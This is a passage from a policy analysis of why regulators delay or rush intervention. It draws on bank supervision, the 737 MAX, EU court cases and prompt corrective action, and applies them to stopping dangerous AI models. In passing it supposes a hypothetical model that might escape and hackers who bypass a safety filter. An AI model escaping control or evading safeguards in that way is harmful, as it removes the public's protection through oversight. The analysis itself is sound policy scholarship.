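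This gives officials considerable freedom and companies limited protection in the meantime. The Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) reports that the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health. Pfizer waited almost four years for a judgment without a suspension. According to a summary published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, the court also rejected Pfizer's argument that the ban violated its legitimate expectations, a principle that protects people who have relied on official assurances.

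The same court was stricter with the European Commission in *Artegodan* (2002), a case about appetite suppressants. The Commission had withdrawn the drugs in 2000 using the same scientific data as in 1996, when it had reached a different decision. The Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals because neither the data nor the assessment of acceptable risk had changed. The American judge in the phenformin case was more willing to accept old data, though officials there had re-examined it. Regular monitoring makes the *Artegodan* problem less likely for AI, since new results arrive each month, but officials would still have to explain what had changed since they last decided not to act.

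If courts applied *Pfizer* to AI, the hypothetical California developer's four monthly counts would probably be more than conjecture about the model's hacking ability, but they would be much weaker evidence that the model might escape or that criminals would obtain it. The European Commission could ask its scientific panel to assess those risks and then act on an incomplete answer. A verbal account of a bypass, like the one Anthropic describes, would probably not be enough unless experts had examined the bypass itself.

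Judging whether an order like the one in June was proportionate would also mean asking whether a narrower measure would have worked. While Anthropic trained its improved filter, Fable 5 might have stayed online with a cruder one that refused every request related to computer security. That would have frustrated many programmers, and a determined hacker might have found a way around it. If officials rejected this option because hackers might bypass the filter, they could have had a good case for a shutdown, provided they had tested it or at least asked experts how well it would work.

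## Why powers to intervene go unused

Officials often don't issue orders, though objections to arbitrary orders assume that they will. FSOC has designated no company since 2014, and EPA's last two emergency pesticide suspensions were almost 38 years apart. Neither record proves that officials missed a danger, because companies may have behaved well or given in to the threat of action. But officials have reasons to wait longer than the public would want, and investigators have documented cases in banking and aviation where they probably did.

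### How sure an official has to be

Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *B* the cost of a missed danger. Stopping the model does harm if it was safe, so the expected cost of an order is (1 − *p*) × *A*. Leaving it alone does harm if it was dangerous, so the expected cost of waiting is *p* × *B*. Officials should act when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which rearranges to

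*p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If, for illustration, a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. Most orders issued near that threshold would turn out to be false alarms, but officials would still be right to issue them.

The official who signs the order faces different consequences. Suppose a false alarm brings her 1 unit of blame and a missed danger brings her 4, but only if the public connects it with her, which happens half the time. Her expected blame for a miss is then 2, so she acts only when the probability of danger is above 33%. She will not act when it is between 5% and 33%, although the public would be better off if she did.

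| Whose costs count | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger | Chance of danger needed for an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| The official's, with blame for every miss | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The official's, with blame for half of all misses | 1 | 2 on average | 33% |
| The same official's, if people mistake half of her correct orders for false alarms | 1 | 2 on average | 40% |

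If an official stops a dangerous model in time, the harm that would have justified the order never occurs, and the developer can say it never would have. The developer also has lawyers and a press office to contest the order, whereas people harmed because an official failed to act may never learn that the official had a warning.

Suppose California's officials could stop a model, and in April they put the chance that the hypothetical developer's model was dangerous at 15%. The expected harm to society would be 3 units from waiting and 0.85 from an order to stop the model, so the order would be better for society. But the official deciding would expect 0.3 units of blame for waiting and 0.85 for acting, so she would have reason to wait. On these figures, an order becomes better for society when the chance of danger reaches about 5%, but better for her only at about 33%. If that chance doubled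 every three months, it would take more than eight months to rise from 5% to 33%, and she would receive eight monthly reports in that time without acting.

Blaming officials for every miss would lower the probability of harm at which they intervene only to 20%. If half of all misses still went unnoticed, the blame for a false alarm would have to fall by 90% to bring that threshold down to 5%. A legislature could reduce that blame by protecting officials who act in good faith, but fear of blame also helps restrain arbitrary orders.

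The formula treats the decision as a single choice between stopping a model and doing nothing. If a decisive test result is due next week, waiting for it may do very little harm. A milder order also does less harm if the alarm is false, so a lower chance of danger is enough to justify it. Some delay is therefore sensible when the chance of danger is between 5% and 33%, which makes it hard to prove in a real case that officials waited too long.

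### The 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mainly technology and life sciences companies, had about $212 billion in assets when it failed on March 10, 2023. Customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion the day before. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's report summarized by the research site beSpacific.

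Supervisors had known about many of SVB's weaknesses for years. In its own 2023 review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 open supervisory findings, or formal demands to fix a problem, at the bank and its parent company. That was about triple the number at similar firms, and twelve of the findings required immediate attention.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Moved SVB into the group of large banks, which face stricter supervision |
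| July 2021 | Rated the parent company satisfactory in every category |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity (the ability to pay depositors on demand) |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued the first finding on how the bank modeled interest-rate risk |
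| February 2023 | Described SVB to the Federal Reserve's board as having significant safety risks |
| March 10, 2023 | Still had their enforcement agreement in draft when the bank failed |

Supervisors could have downgraded SVB sooner. In late 2021 the team considered rating the company's governance deficient, but they and their superiors decided they lacked support for that rating because an earlier team had called the company satisfactory a few months before. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to demand less of banks and to meet a higher burden of proof. No written policy required this, but staff inferred it from internal discussions and how colleagues behaved.

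In 2021, for example, supervisors told SVB to expect an informal enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Their legal powers had hardly changed, but they believed that acting on weak evidence would now have worse consequences for them, which means *A* in the formula had increased.

Under the rules of the time, the August 2022 downgrade created a presumption that supervisors would take enforcement action, but they spent more than seven months developing an agreement. The San Francisco Federal Reserve, the board's supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and California's banking regulator all took part in the drafting, and they also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything.

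A fixed threshold made matters worse. Stricter standards applied to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. As SVB grew toward that figure, senior officials worried that supervisors would impose those standards early, and supervisors held back. The threshold guaranteed closer attention to banks above it but discouraged officials from using their judgment about banks below it. Officials who oversee AI could make the same mistake if they leave a model alone just because it was trained on slightly less than 10^26 operations and the rules don't cover it.

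There were also too few supervisors. The hours they scheduled for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew quickly. Across the country, bank assets grew 37% from 2016 to 2022 while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. According to the Federal Reserve's account of its supervision, SVB's examiners had mostly worked on smaller banks until 2021, so they may have lacked experience with a bank as complex as SVB.

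Supervisors also depended on SVB's own models. In April 2022, the bank responded to a breach of its internal limit on interest-rate risk by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there. It also repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests and switched to milder assumptions. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", although the shortfall violated a federal regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action. Even a breach of a fixed rule did not produce a response, because officials first had to recognize the breach and the bank had described it as something else.

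The review's conclusions are limited because the reviewers knew the bank had failed, and nobody has examined as closely the banks that received many supervisory findings and survived. Michael Barr, who led the review, had overseen supervision at the Federal Reserve since July 2022 and had some interest in tracing the trouble to earlier policies. An informal agreement delivered in late 2022 might not have saved SVB. But supervisors had plenty of information and still had not used their enforcement powers after 16 months of serious findings on liquidity.

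### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. On November 7, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA completed a risk analysis on December 3, nearly four weeks after issuing the directive.

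AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA's analysis projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the model's service life if nobody corrected the problem. The FAA also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, and it left the aircraft in service. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346. The FAA grounded the model on March 13, 100 days after completing the analysis.

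The projected 15 crashes are less damning than they look, because most would have come years later, when many more of the aircraft were in service. The projection also assumed that nobody fixed the fault, and Boeing was working on new software. If the crashes were spread evenly over the 45 years, the chance of one in any four months would be about 10%, and it would be much lower with the small fleet of late 2018. Whether that risk justified grounding the aircraft depends on how one weighs disruption to airlines and passengers against the possible loss of more than a hundred lives.

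Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA after the grounding, told Congress the agency had believed its directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). Perhaps officials would have judged the same evidence differently in December if they had not already approved a remedy in November. To ground the aircraft, they would have had to say their own directive was inadequate.

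After the second crash, China grounded the model on March 11, the European Union on March 12, and the FAA on March 13. The evidence had changed over those three days, but so had the blame the FAA could expect. Because other regulators had already made the same judgment, it risked little blame for a false alarm and much more if it let the model keep flying and there was a third crash.

### The same bank under two examiners

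Disasters can show that officials were slow in a particular case, but they provide little evidence of how lenient officials usually are. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012; final version 2014) measures leniency using state-chartered banks in the US, many of which alternate between state and federal examiners on a rotation that the law fixes in advance. Two regulators therefore apply the same rules to the same bank, and a bank in trouble cannot choose the more lenient one.

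Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the comparison is within each bank, differences between good and bad banks cannot explain the gap. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

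The difference in downgrades could mean that federal examiners were too harsh. But the more lenient a bank's state examiners were compared with their federal colleagues, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later. States with more lenient supervision also had more bank failures, though this link is less certain than the difference in downgrades because those states might have had weaker economies to begin with.

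Banks also reported more delinquent loans and lower profits under federal regulators. Either the federal examiners found bad loans that their state colleagues had missed, or banks were more candid when they expected a strict examiner. Similarly, the hypothetical developer's monthly count may be less reliable if the developer knows that nobody will question it than if an inspector can rerun the test.

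The 2012 version of the study attributed part of the gap to capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulator. In a later version, Agarwal and colleagues emphasized that state regulators cared more about the local economy and had fewer staff and less money. They found no evidence that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them. These findings are slightly worrying for California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters. A state office could be honest and still hesitate to stop a company that employs thousands of local people and pays substantial taxes.

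### What an order reveals about the regulator

Boot and Thakor's *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993) attributes forbearance, the choice not to use an available power, to the regulator's concern for its reputation. The public cannot directly observe how well a regulator monitors banks. When the regulator closes a bank, people learn that the bank was in bad shape and suspect that the regulator monitored it poorly. To protect its reputation, the regulator therefore keeps open some banks that it should close, hoping they recover.

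Suppose, in the earlier formula, that issuing any order brings the official an extra loss *R*, because it suggests that she should have noticed the problem sooner. She then acts only when *p* is above (*A* + *R*)/(*A* + *B*). With her personal losses of *A* = 1 and *B* = 2, an *R* of 1 raises the threshold from 33% to 67%. If *R* is 2, she never acts, even when she is certain of the danger.

This model fits the FAA's position after its November directive quite well. It fits SVB less well, because the supervisors who hesitated in 2021 had not given the earlier rating themselves. They seem to have worried more that their institution would look inconsistent. For AI, the model predicts that officials who tested a system before its release will be slower to stop it afterward, which is a reason to give the decision to stop it to people who did not test it.

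Forbearance can also be good for the public. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2011) considers a regulator that screens banks before they open. If it closes one, depositors may conclude that its screening is poor and withdraw money from sound banks as well. Leaving a weak bank open may then do less damage than closing it. The argument applies to AI only if customers rely so heavily on official testing that stopping one approved model would make them abandon others that were safe, and few customers rely on it that heavily yet.

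Lobbying adds to the pressure against acting. A company facing an order has a lot to lose and knows whom to lobby, while the order's benefits are spread thinly over people who don't know about it. Members of the Senate Banking Committee asked the Federal Reserve about reports that its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, had pressured or removed bank examiners after bank executives complained to her. The senators cited reports rather than findings, but an examiner who believed the reports would have reason to issue fewer demands, just as SVB's supervisors responded to an unwritten policy.

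### Why courts rarely make officials act

Courts increase the imbalance between the two errors, because a company can usually sue over a restriction, but someone who wants officials to restrict a company usually cannot force them to.

The leading American case on agency inaction is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked FDA to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose. FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges presumptively may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has limited resources and knows better than a court how to use them. It added that an agency that declines to act generally does not use its coercive power over anyone's liberty or property.

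Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for when to enforce. The justices also left open whether courts could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Plaintiffs seldom succeed with that argument, because being slow or cautious does not amount to abandoning those duties.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists sued the federal government, claiming it was letting off-road vehicles damage land that might become protected wilderness. The law required officials to manage the land so that it stayed suitable for preservation. The Supreme Court agreed that this was a duty but refused to enforce it, because the law let officials decide how to meet that broad goal and courts can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. A statute that told an agency to "protect the public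 from dangerous AI" would have the same weakness.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) shows that courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule. In 1999, several organizations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and EPA denied the petition in 2003. The Supreme Court distinguished refusals to make rules from refusals to enforce them because the former are less frequent, depend more on law than on staffing, and come with a public explanation. By five votes to four, the Court ruled that EPA had to base its answer on the statute's test, which was whether the gases endangered the public, and not on unrelated policy reasons such as the president's foreign negotiations.

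EPA could still have declined to regulate if it had given a proper reason, and it did not find that greenhouse gases were dangerous until December 2009, ten years after the petition. A remedy that slow would be useless against a model that improves every month, but it does suggest how to draft a better law. If the statute says that officials "may" suspend a hazardous model, a court will probably not intervene when they don't. If it says that they "shall" decide within 30 days whether a model is hazardous and publish their reasons, a court can at least order them to decide.

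The EU has a dedicated lawsuit for official inaction, called an action for failure to act. Before suing, the claimant must formally ask the EU institution to act. If the institution does not state its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to sue. A refusal normally counts as a position and ends the case, although the claimant may sometimes be able to challenge the refusal separately. Private parties can sue only over a measure that the institution should have addressed to them or that would have concerned them directly.

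Article 93 of the AI Act says only that the European Commission "may" request the withdrawal of an AI model, which leaves little room to force the Commission to restrict one. A clear duty with a deadline is easier to enforce. In 2015, Sweden won a case against the Commission for failing to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals, which a regulation had required by December 13, 2013. The Commission had wanted to study the economic effects first, but the EU's General Court ruled that this did not excuse the delay.

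### The 2025–2026 narrowing of bank supervisors' discretion

American bank regulators have made it harder for their own examiners to act early. Federal law lets the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issue orders against an "unsafe or unsound practice", a term Congress never defined. The two agencies defined it in a rule that took effect on November 2, 2026. Under the definition in OCC (2026), a practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances already, or be likely, if it continues, to harm them or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk.

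Examiners can still issue findings under a lower standard, when they could reasonably expect such harm under foreseeable conditions or when a bank has broken a banking law. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

Supporters say that examiners had been spending too much of their own and the banks' time on policies and paperwork, and that they were making policy in private, one bank at a time, instead of through public rules. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* predicts that the rule will reduce overreach and make examiners more consistent, though it warns that success depends on implementation. In a statement by the Federal Reserve (2025), Bowman described its own changes as sharpening the focus of supervision rather than narrowing it.

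SVB's failure supports this side more than critics usually admit. By the categories in the Federal Reserve's list, about 13 of the 31 open findings concerned computer systems, data and information security. Six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest-rate risk, the two problems that brought the bank down. If examiners had written fewer findings about information security, they might have pressed harder on liquidity and interest-rate risk.

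Barr (2025) counters in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* that bad management shows up in weak controls and unclear responsibility before it causes financial losses, so examiners who wait until financial harm is likely will often be too late. In his example, a bank has very poor controls against money laundering but has not broken the law. Examiners might be unable to demand improvements without linking the controls to material financial harm.

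The two agencies had asked whether to define "likely" with a number, such as 10% or 51%, and decided not to. They said only that harm must be more than speculative or merely possible. Several commenters objected that requiring likely harm would rule out action against unlikely disasters. They have a point because, as with "imminent hazard", a small chance of a very costly failure may justify an order without counting as likely. The law would then prevent even an official whose incentives matched society's from issuing the order.

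The agencies answer that their standard for findings could have dealt with SVB, since examiners in 2022 could have foreseen a steep rise in interest rates. That is probably true, but the problem at SVB was that supervisors issued dozens of findings and did not follow them up forcefully. Under the new rule, a bank's failure to fix a finding is not in itself an unsafe practice, so examiners would also have to show likely harm to escalate on that ground. They could still act on a violation of law, such as SVB's liquidity shortfall.

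Other changes affect the follow-up more directly. According to Barr, the Federal Reserve has removed the presumption that seriously deficient large banks face enforcement action. That presumption had prompted SVB's supervisors to start drafting their agreement. The Fed also planned to cut supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by 30% by the end of 2026, and to let some banks' internal auditors decide whether the bank had fixed a problem. In October, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Fed would also raise the size at which tougher standards apply to banks.

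Both sides are still arguing about what SVB shows, and Barr and Bowman each have a record to defend. The Federal Reserve hired an outside firm, Starling, to conduct a new review, the *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, saying that internal staff had done the first one quickly and with a limited scope. In September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* that Bowman thought the early results supported new reporting practices among supervisors. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already worried that the new review would shift blame away from the deregulation that Bowman voted for.

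### When officials act too fast

Officials sometimes act too early or against the wrong target. Commerce imposed its June 2026 order on Anthropic three days after the models' release, on evidence outsiders still cannot check. In May 2011, health officials in Hamburg named Spanish cucumbers as a source of a deadly *E. coli* outbreak. Tests soon showed the cucumbers did not carry the outbreak strain, and investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouts. By then, shoppers across Europe had stopped buying Spanish vegetables.

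The formula for blame can also explain these cases. During a visible emergency, nearly everyone will know if officials miss something. If a miss would bring an official 40 units of blame and a false alarm only 1, she will act when the chance of danger is above 2.4%, a lower threshold than society's 5%. If she gains from hurting a company that her superiors dislike, a false alarm benefits her, and she may act with no evidence of danger.

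Officials can therefore be too slow with one danger and too hasty with another under the same law. They notice a frightening report from a well-known company at once, but not a count that rises from 28 to 43 in a monthly filing. Broader powers would do little to help them notice the filing and could make a hasty order in response to the report more likely.

It is hard to say whether regulators more often miss dangers or act on false alarms. Investigators write long reports about missed dangers, but a false alarm may never come to light because nobody can observe what the product would have done without the intervention. The examiner study is the best evidence that regulators are too reluctant to intervene, because it does not start from a disaster. It covers routine judgments about small banks, and the regular reports that AI developers now send to governments are more like those bank examinations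 than like the *E. coli* outbreak, so delay is probably the greater risk with them.

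## Numerical guides, mandatory steps and scheduled revision

If officials tend to wait too long, a legislature can limit their discretion without relying on a single fixed trigger. It can require stricter measures as an indicator worsens, publish a numerical guide to action that officials may depart from, or require officials to revise the rules on a schedule. Bank regulators have tried mandatory steps and numerical guides, and air-quality regulators have tried scheduled revision.

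### Mandatory steps for failing banks

In 1991 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 72 cases of unsafe banking. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks. GAO concluded that they should have used stronger measures in 37 of the cases, where they had left known causes uncorrected or the bank had repeatedly ignored them.

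That December, Congress created prompt corrective action, under which measures against a bank become stricter as its capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the deposit insurance fund. The ratios below come from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Regulators have since raised some of the other ratios.

| Category | Capital as a share of total assets | Main consequences |
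|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Less than 4% | A plan to restore capital, limits on growth and no dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Less than 3% | At least one further measure, such as a forced sale of shares or the dismissal of managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less, by a narrower definition of capital | Closure within 90 days, unless regulators justify an alternative |

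Regulators also compare capital with assets weighted by risk, and a bank that fails any one measure drops to the lower category.

govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* generally gives an undercapitalized bank 45 days to submit its plan and the regulator 60 days to decide on it. If the bank submits no acceptable plan, or fails to carry one out, the regulator must treat it as significantly undercapitalized.

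Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator to take over the bank. The regulator may do something else only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees and the regulator documents why the alternative is better. That decision lapses after another 90 days, when the regulator must either close the bank or justify an alternative again. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank's capital is still that low on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it became critically undercapitalized. The exception is a bank that meets several conditions, including a positive net worth, and that the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify as viable.

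The steps are therefore less mechanical than the name suggests. Regulators at first choose from a list of measures, then have to justify leaving the bank open, and finally have to vouch for it personally. They can also use their judgment to treat a bank more strictly. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, a regulator can impose some of the next category's measures on a bank in an unsafe condition, even if its capital is adequate.

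### Why the steps came too late

Prompt corrective action faced little strain in its first 15 years, before the financial crisis. In 2007, GAO found that regulators had generally applied it properly and had usually responded to problems before a bank's capital fell. But between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below one of the three lower thresholds, and 270 of them failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. By the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 were open and free of serious trouble.

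The median loss on these failures was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without falling below a threshold, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the mandatory steps had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Losses this large mean the capital figures were badly wrong. Suppose a bank closes with reported capital of 2%, so it owes $98 for every $100 of assets on its books. If the insurance fund loses $27.70 and the costs of closing are small, the assets were worth about $70.

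Reported capital falls late because a bad loan reduces it only when the bank recognizes the loss. Other indicators moved much sooner. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0% at healthy ones. GAO also built a model that combined capital with earnings, bad loans, liquid assets and unstable funding. In early 2008, the model's estimated chance of failure within a year averaged 20% for banks that later failed without crossing a capital threshold, and about 3% for healthy banks.

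Nearly half of the banks that failed did so after two or fewer quarters with capital below the threshold. Submitting a plan and getting it approved could take 105 days of that time. Of the 270 banks that failed after falling below a threshold, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when the process began, so they skipped the earlier steps.

Regulators usually knew a bank was in trouble before it failed. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that more than four-fifths had been on a watch list in their last two years, typically for 631 days before they failed. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% for failures after June 2009, so regulators did act faster once banks were failing every week. Supervisors later handled Silicon Valley Bank much as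 regulators had handled the 60 earlier failures.

GAO recommended considering additional triggers that would force regulators to act earlier, but warned that a more sensitive trigger would catch more healthy banks. For example, if 300 of 8,300 banks were going to fail, and an indicator flagged 80% of those and only 5% of the sound ones, it would produce 240 correct warnings and 400 false alarms. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each warning led to an inspection, but not if it led to a closure.

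Some critics wanted to replace the trigger. *Fixing prompt corrective action* notes that failed banks caused higher average losses during the crisis than before Congress introduced the steps, and proposes an indicator that accounts for bad loans. That comparison is weak, because the collapse in property prices would have raised losses under any system. GAO's own comparison is also a poor guide to what would have happened without the steps, because the 25 banks that never crossed a threshold may have had more capital and less cash than the others.

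In American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision admits that the mandatory steps do not prevent losses but says they ensure that regulators close hopeless banks promptly and consistently. Regulators told GAO that the steps helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to spare them, and that many banks held extra capital to stay above the thresholds. Nobody has measured the losses that this extra capital prevented. The evidence against capital as a trigger is therefore much stronger than the evidence against mandatory steps.

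An AI law could make the same mistake with the hypothetical California developer. The developer's count of captured networks is a late indicator, like a bank's capital, while the model's success rate on individual steps changes earlier, as a bank's figure for bad loans does.

### A number that officials may overrule

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up when lending grows dangerously fast and may use in a crisis. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, designed it after 2008. Each country's authority sets the buffer for all banks that lend there, normally between zero and 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

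A formula suggests the level. Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) tells officials to divide the debt of households and businesses by the country's GDP and subtract the long-term trend of that ratio. The result, *g*, is a gap in percentage points. The suggested buffer is zero if *g* is 2 or less and 2.5% if *g* is 10 or more. In between it is

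2.5% × (*g* − 2)/8,

so a gap of 6 gives 1.25%.

The Committee tested other indicators, including GDP growth, property prices and bank profits, and found that this one gave the best warning of past crises. The Committee still expects officials to use judgment, because the formula can mislead. Suppose private debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 148%, so the suggested buffer is zero. If GDP then falls by 4% and nobody borrows or repays anything, the ratio rises to about 156%. With the trend unchanged, the suggested buffer rises to almost 2%, just when banks need to keep lending.

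Officials must take the guide into account and publish it regularly, but they need not follow it. They should explain what information they used and how it affected their decision. The Committee expects them to review the buffer at least quarterly and comment on it at least once a year.

British and American officials have used this freedom differently. In the late 2010s, private debt in both countries was below its long-term trend, so the formula suggested zero. The Bank of England nevertheless raised its buffer to 1%, then cut it to zero in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, which freed banks to use that capital. The Federal Reserve adopted its version in 2016 and kept it at zero through at least 2025, so it had no buffer to release in 2020 and relied on other measures.

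The British buffer has been at 2% since July 2023. Officials kept it there last December even though household and corporate debt remained low, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025). They did so again on November 26, 2026. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that regulators will consider lowering other minimum requirements on domestic lending to offset the buffer.

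With private debt that low, the formula would probably still give zero. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day, raises concerns about government debt, opaque financing of AI companies and the difficulty of controlling AI agents. A formula based on private borrowing in Britain would miss most of these risks. Other countries have also stopped waiting for a credit boom before setting a buffer. A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024) describes the practice of setting a buffer above zero even when risks are neither high nor low.

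The guide seems to have had little influence on decisions. Döme and Sigmund found in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* that European authorities followed neither the Basel formula nor the other indicators that an EU body had recommended. This could be seen as a failure of guided discretion, since a number that officials don't follow doesn't make them more predictable. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* argues that the gap has been a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness, and that some critics misunderstand its role. Even if the indicator is robust, a company trying to predict the next decision would learn more from officials' past explanations than from the formula.

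An AI authority could publish a similar guide, perhaps one that suggested stricter safeguards as a model's success rate rose, but it would have to reverse the timing. Banks get up to 12 months' notice before a buffer rises, while a cut takes effect at once, because the greatest danger in a banking crisis is that lending stops. With a dangerous model, officials would want to tighten safeguards quickly and relax them slowly. A year's notice would make the guide useless for a model that improves as fast as the California developer's.

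### Rules that officials must revisit

A numerical guide or a set of mandatory steps can be right when officials write it and wrong a few years later. Adaptive regulation deals with this by planning the revision in advance. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions for it. Lawmakers must commit early to re-examining the policy, and someone must gather the new evidence that the re-examination will need. A review date alone does not meet the second condition, since officials may reach it without any new evidence.

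Bennear and Wiener, in *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), distinguish two ways of revising a rule. Officials can decide what to change at each review, or a formula written in advance can change the rule automatically as new data arrive.

Under the Clean Air Act, the best-known American example of scheduled review, EPA must review its national limits on six common air pollutants every five years, but officials decide whether to change them. EPA staff assemble the new research and estimate how much harm each pollutant does at levels the current limit allows. An independent scientific committee comments and recommends changes. The head of EPA then proposes to keep or change each limit, takes public comments and makes a final decision.

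The reviews often run late. EPA set its limit for lead in 1978 and first changed it in 2008, cutting it by 90% after a court imposed a deadline. It set its first limits for fine particles in 1997 and finished the next three reviews in 2006, 2012 and 2020, each more than five years after the last. After EPA sets a new limit, officials still have to identify the areas that exceed it, and states have to write plans for reducing pollution.

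A schedule also leaves room for discretion. In December 2020 EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. A new administration reopened the question and lowered the limit to 9 in February 2024, relying largely on the same body of research. But outsiders can enforce the schedule itself. The Supreme Court's decision on off-road vehicles made clear that judges will order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, and completing a review by a given date is such a step.

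### Updating AI thresholds

A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, then five years after a model is built, a developer can match its abilities with about one-thirteenth of the computing power. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and note that the final draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 provided for almost no updating beyond an inflation adjustment.

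Its successor, SB 53, does better, but only by requiring the Department of Technology to make annual recommendations, the first of which are due by January 1, 2027. If the legislature adopted them through an ordinary bill that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, matching a given model would take about 40% less computing power than when the department reported.

The EU's procedure is faster in principle. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold, without new legislation, when technology makes this necessary. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The Act sets no fixed interval for amendments, so the Commission decides when one is necessary.

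Arnold and Bernardo identify three obstacles to giving an agency this kind of power: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that the agency will extend the law to things they never intended, and the agency may lack the expertise. They suggest reviews at predictable intervals, with the power to make urgent changes in between. They also suggest a clause that states the law's purpose and limits future updates to that purpose. For example, the clause could confine the law to the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk, which would stop an agency from using a law about catastrophes to regulate ordinary chatbots.

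A formula would avoid the wait. The legislature could make a threshold of 10^26 operations halve every 16 months, and it would reach 10^25 in about four and a half years. Developers could easily plan for this. But if efficiency improved only half as fast as expected, the threshold would by then be about a third of what it should be. The threshold might even need to rise, because experience may show that some large models are harmless. A formula based on one trend cannot account for that, which is a good reason to combine it with a review.

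### Changing the rule and acting in one case

When officials revise a threshold, they change the law for everyone, usually after public notice and comment, whereas officials who order one developer to stop a model are applying the law to particular facts and must give that developer a hearing. The air-quality reviews and the countercyclical buffer change general requirements, while prompt corrective action lets regulators act against a single bank. An agency that can only revise rules cannot respond to a sudden danger from one model.

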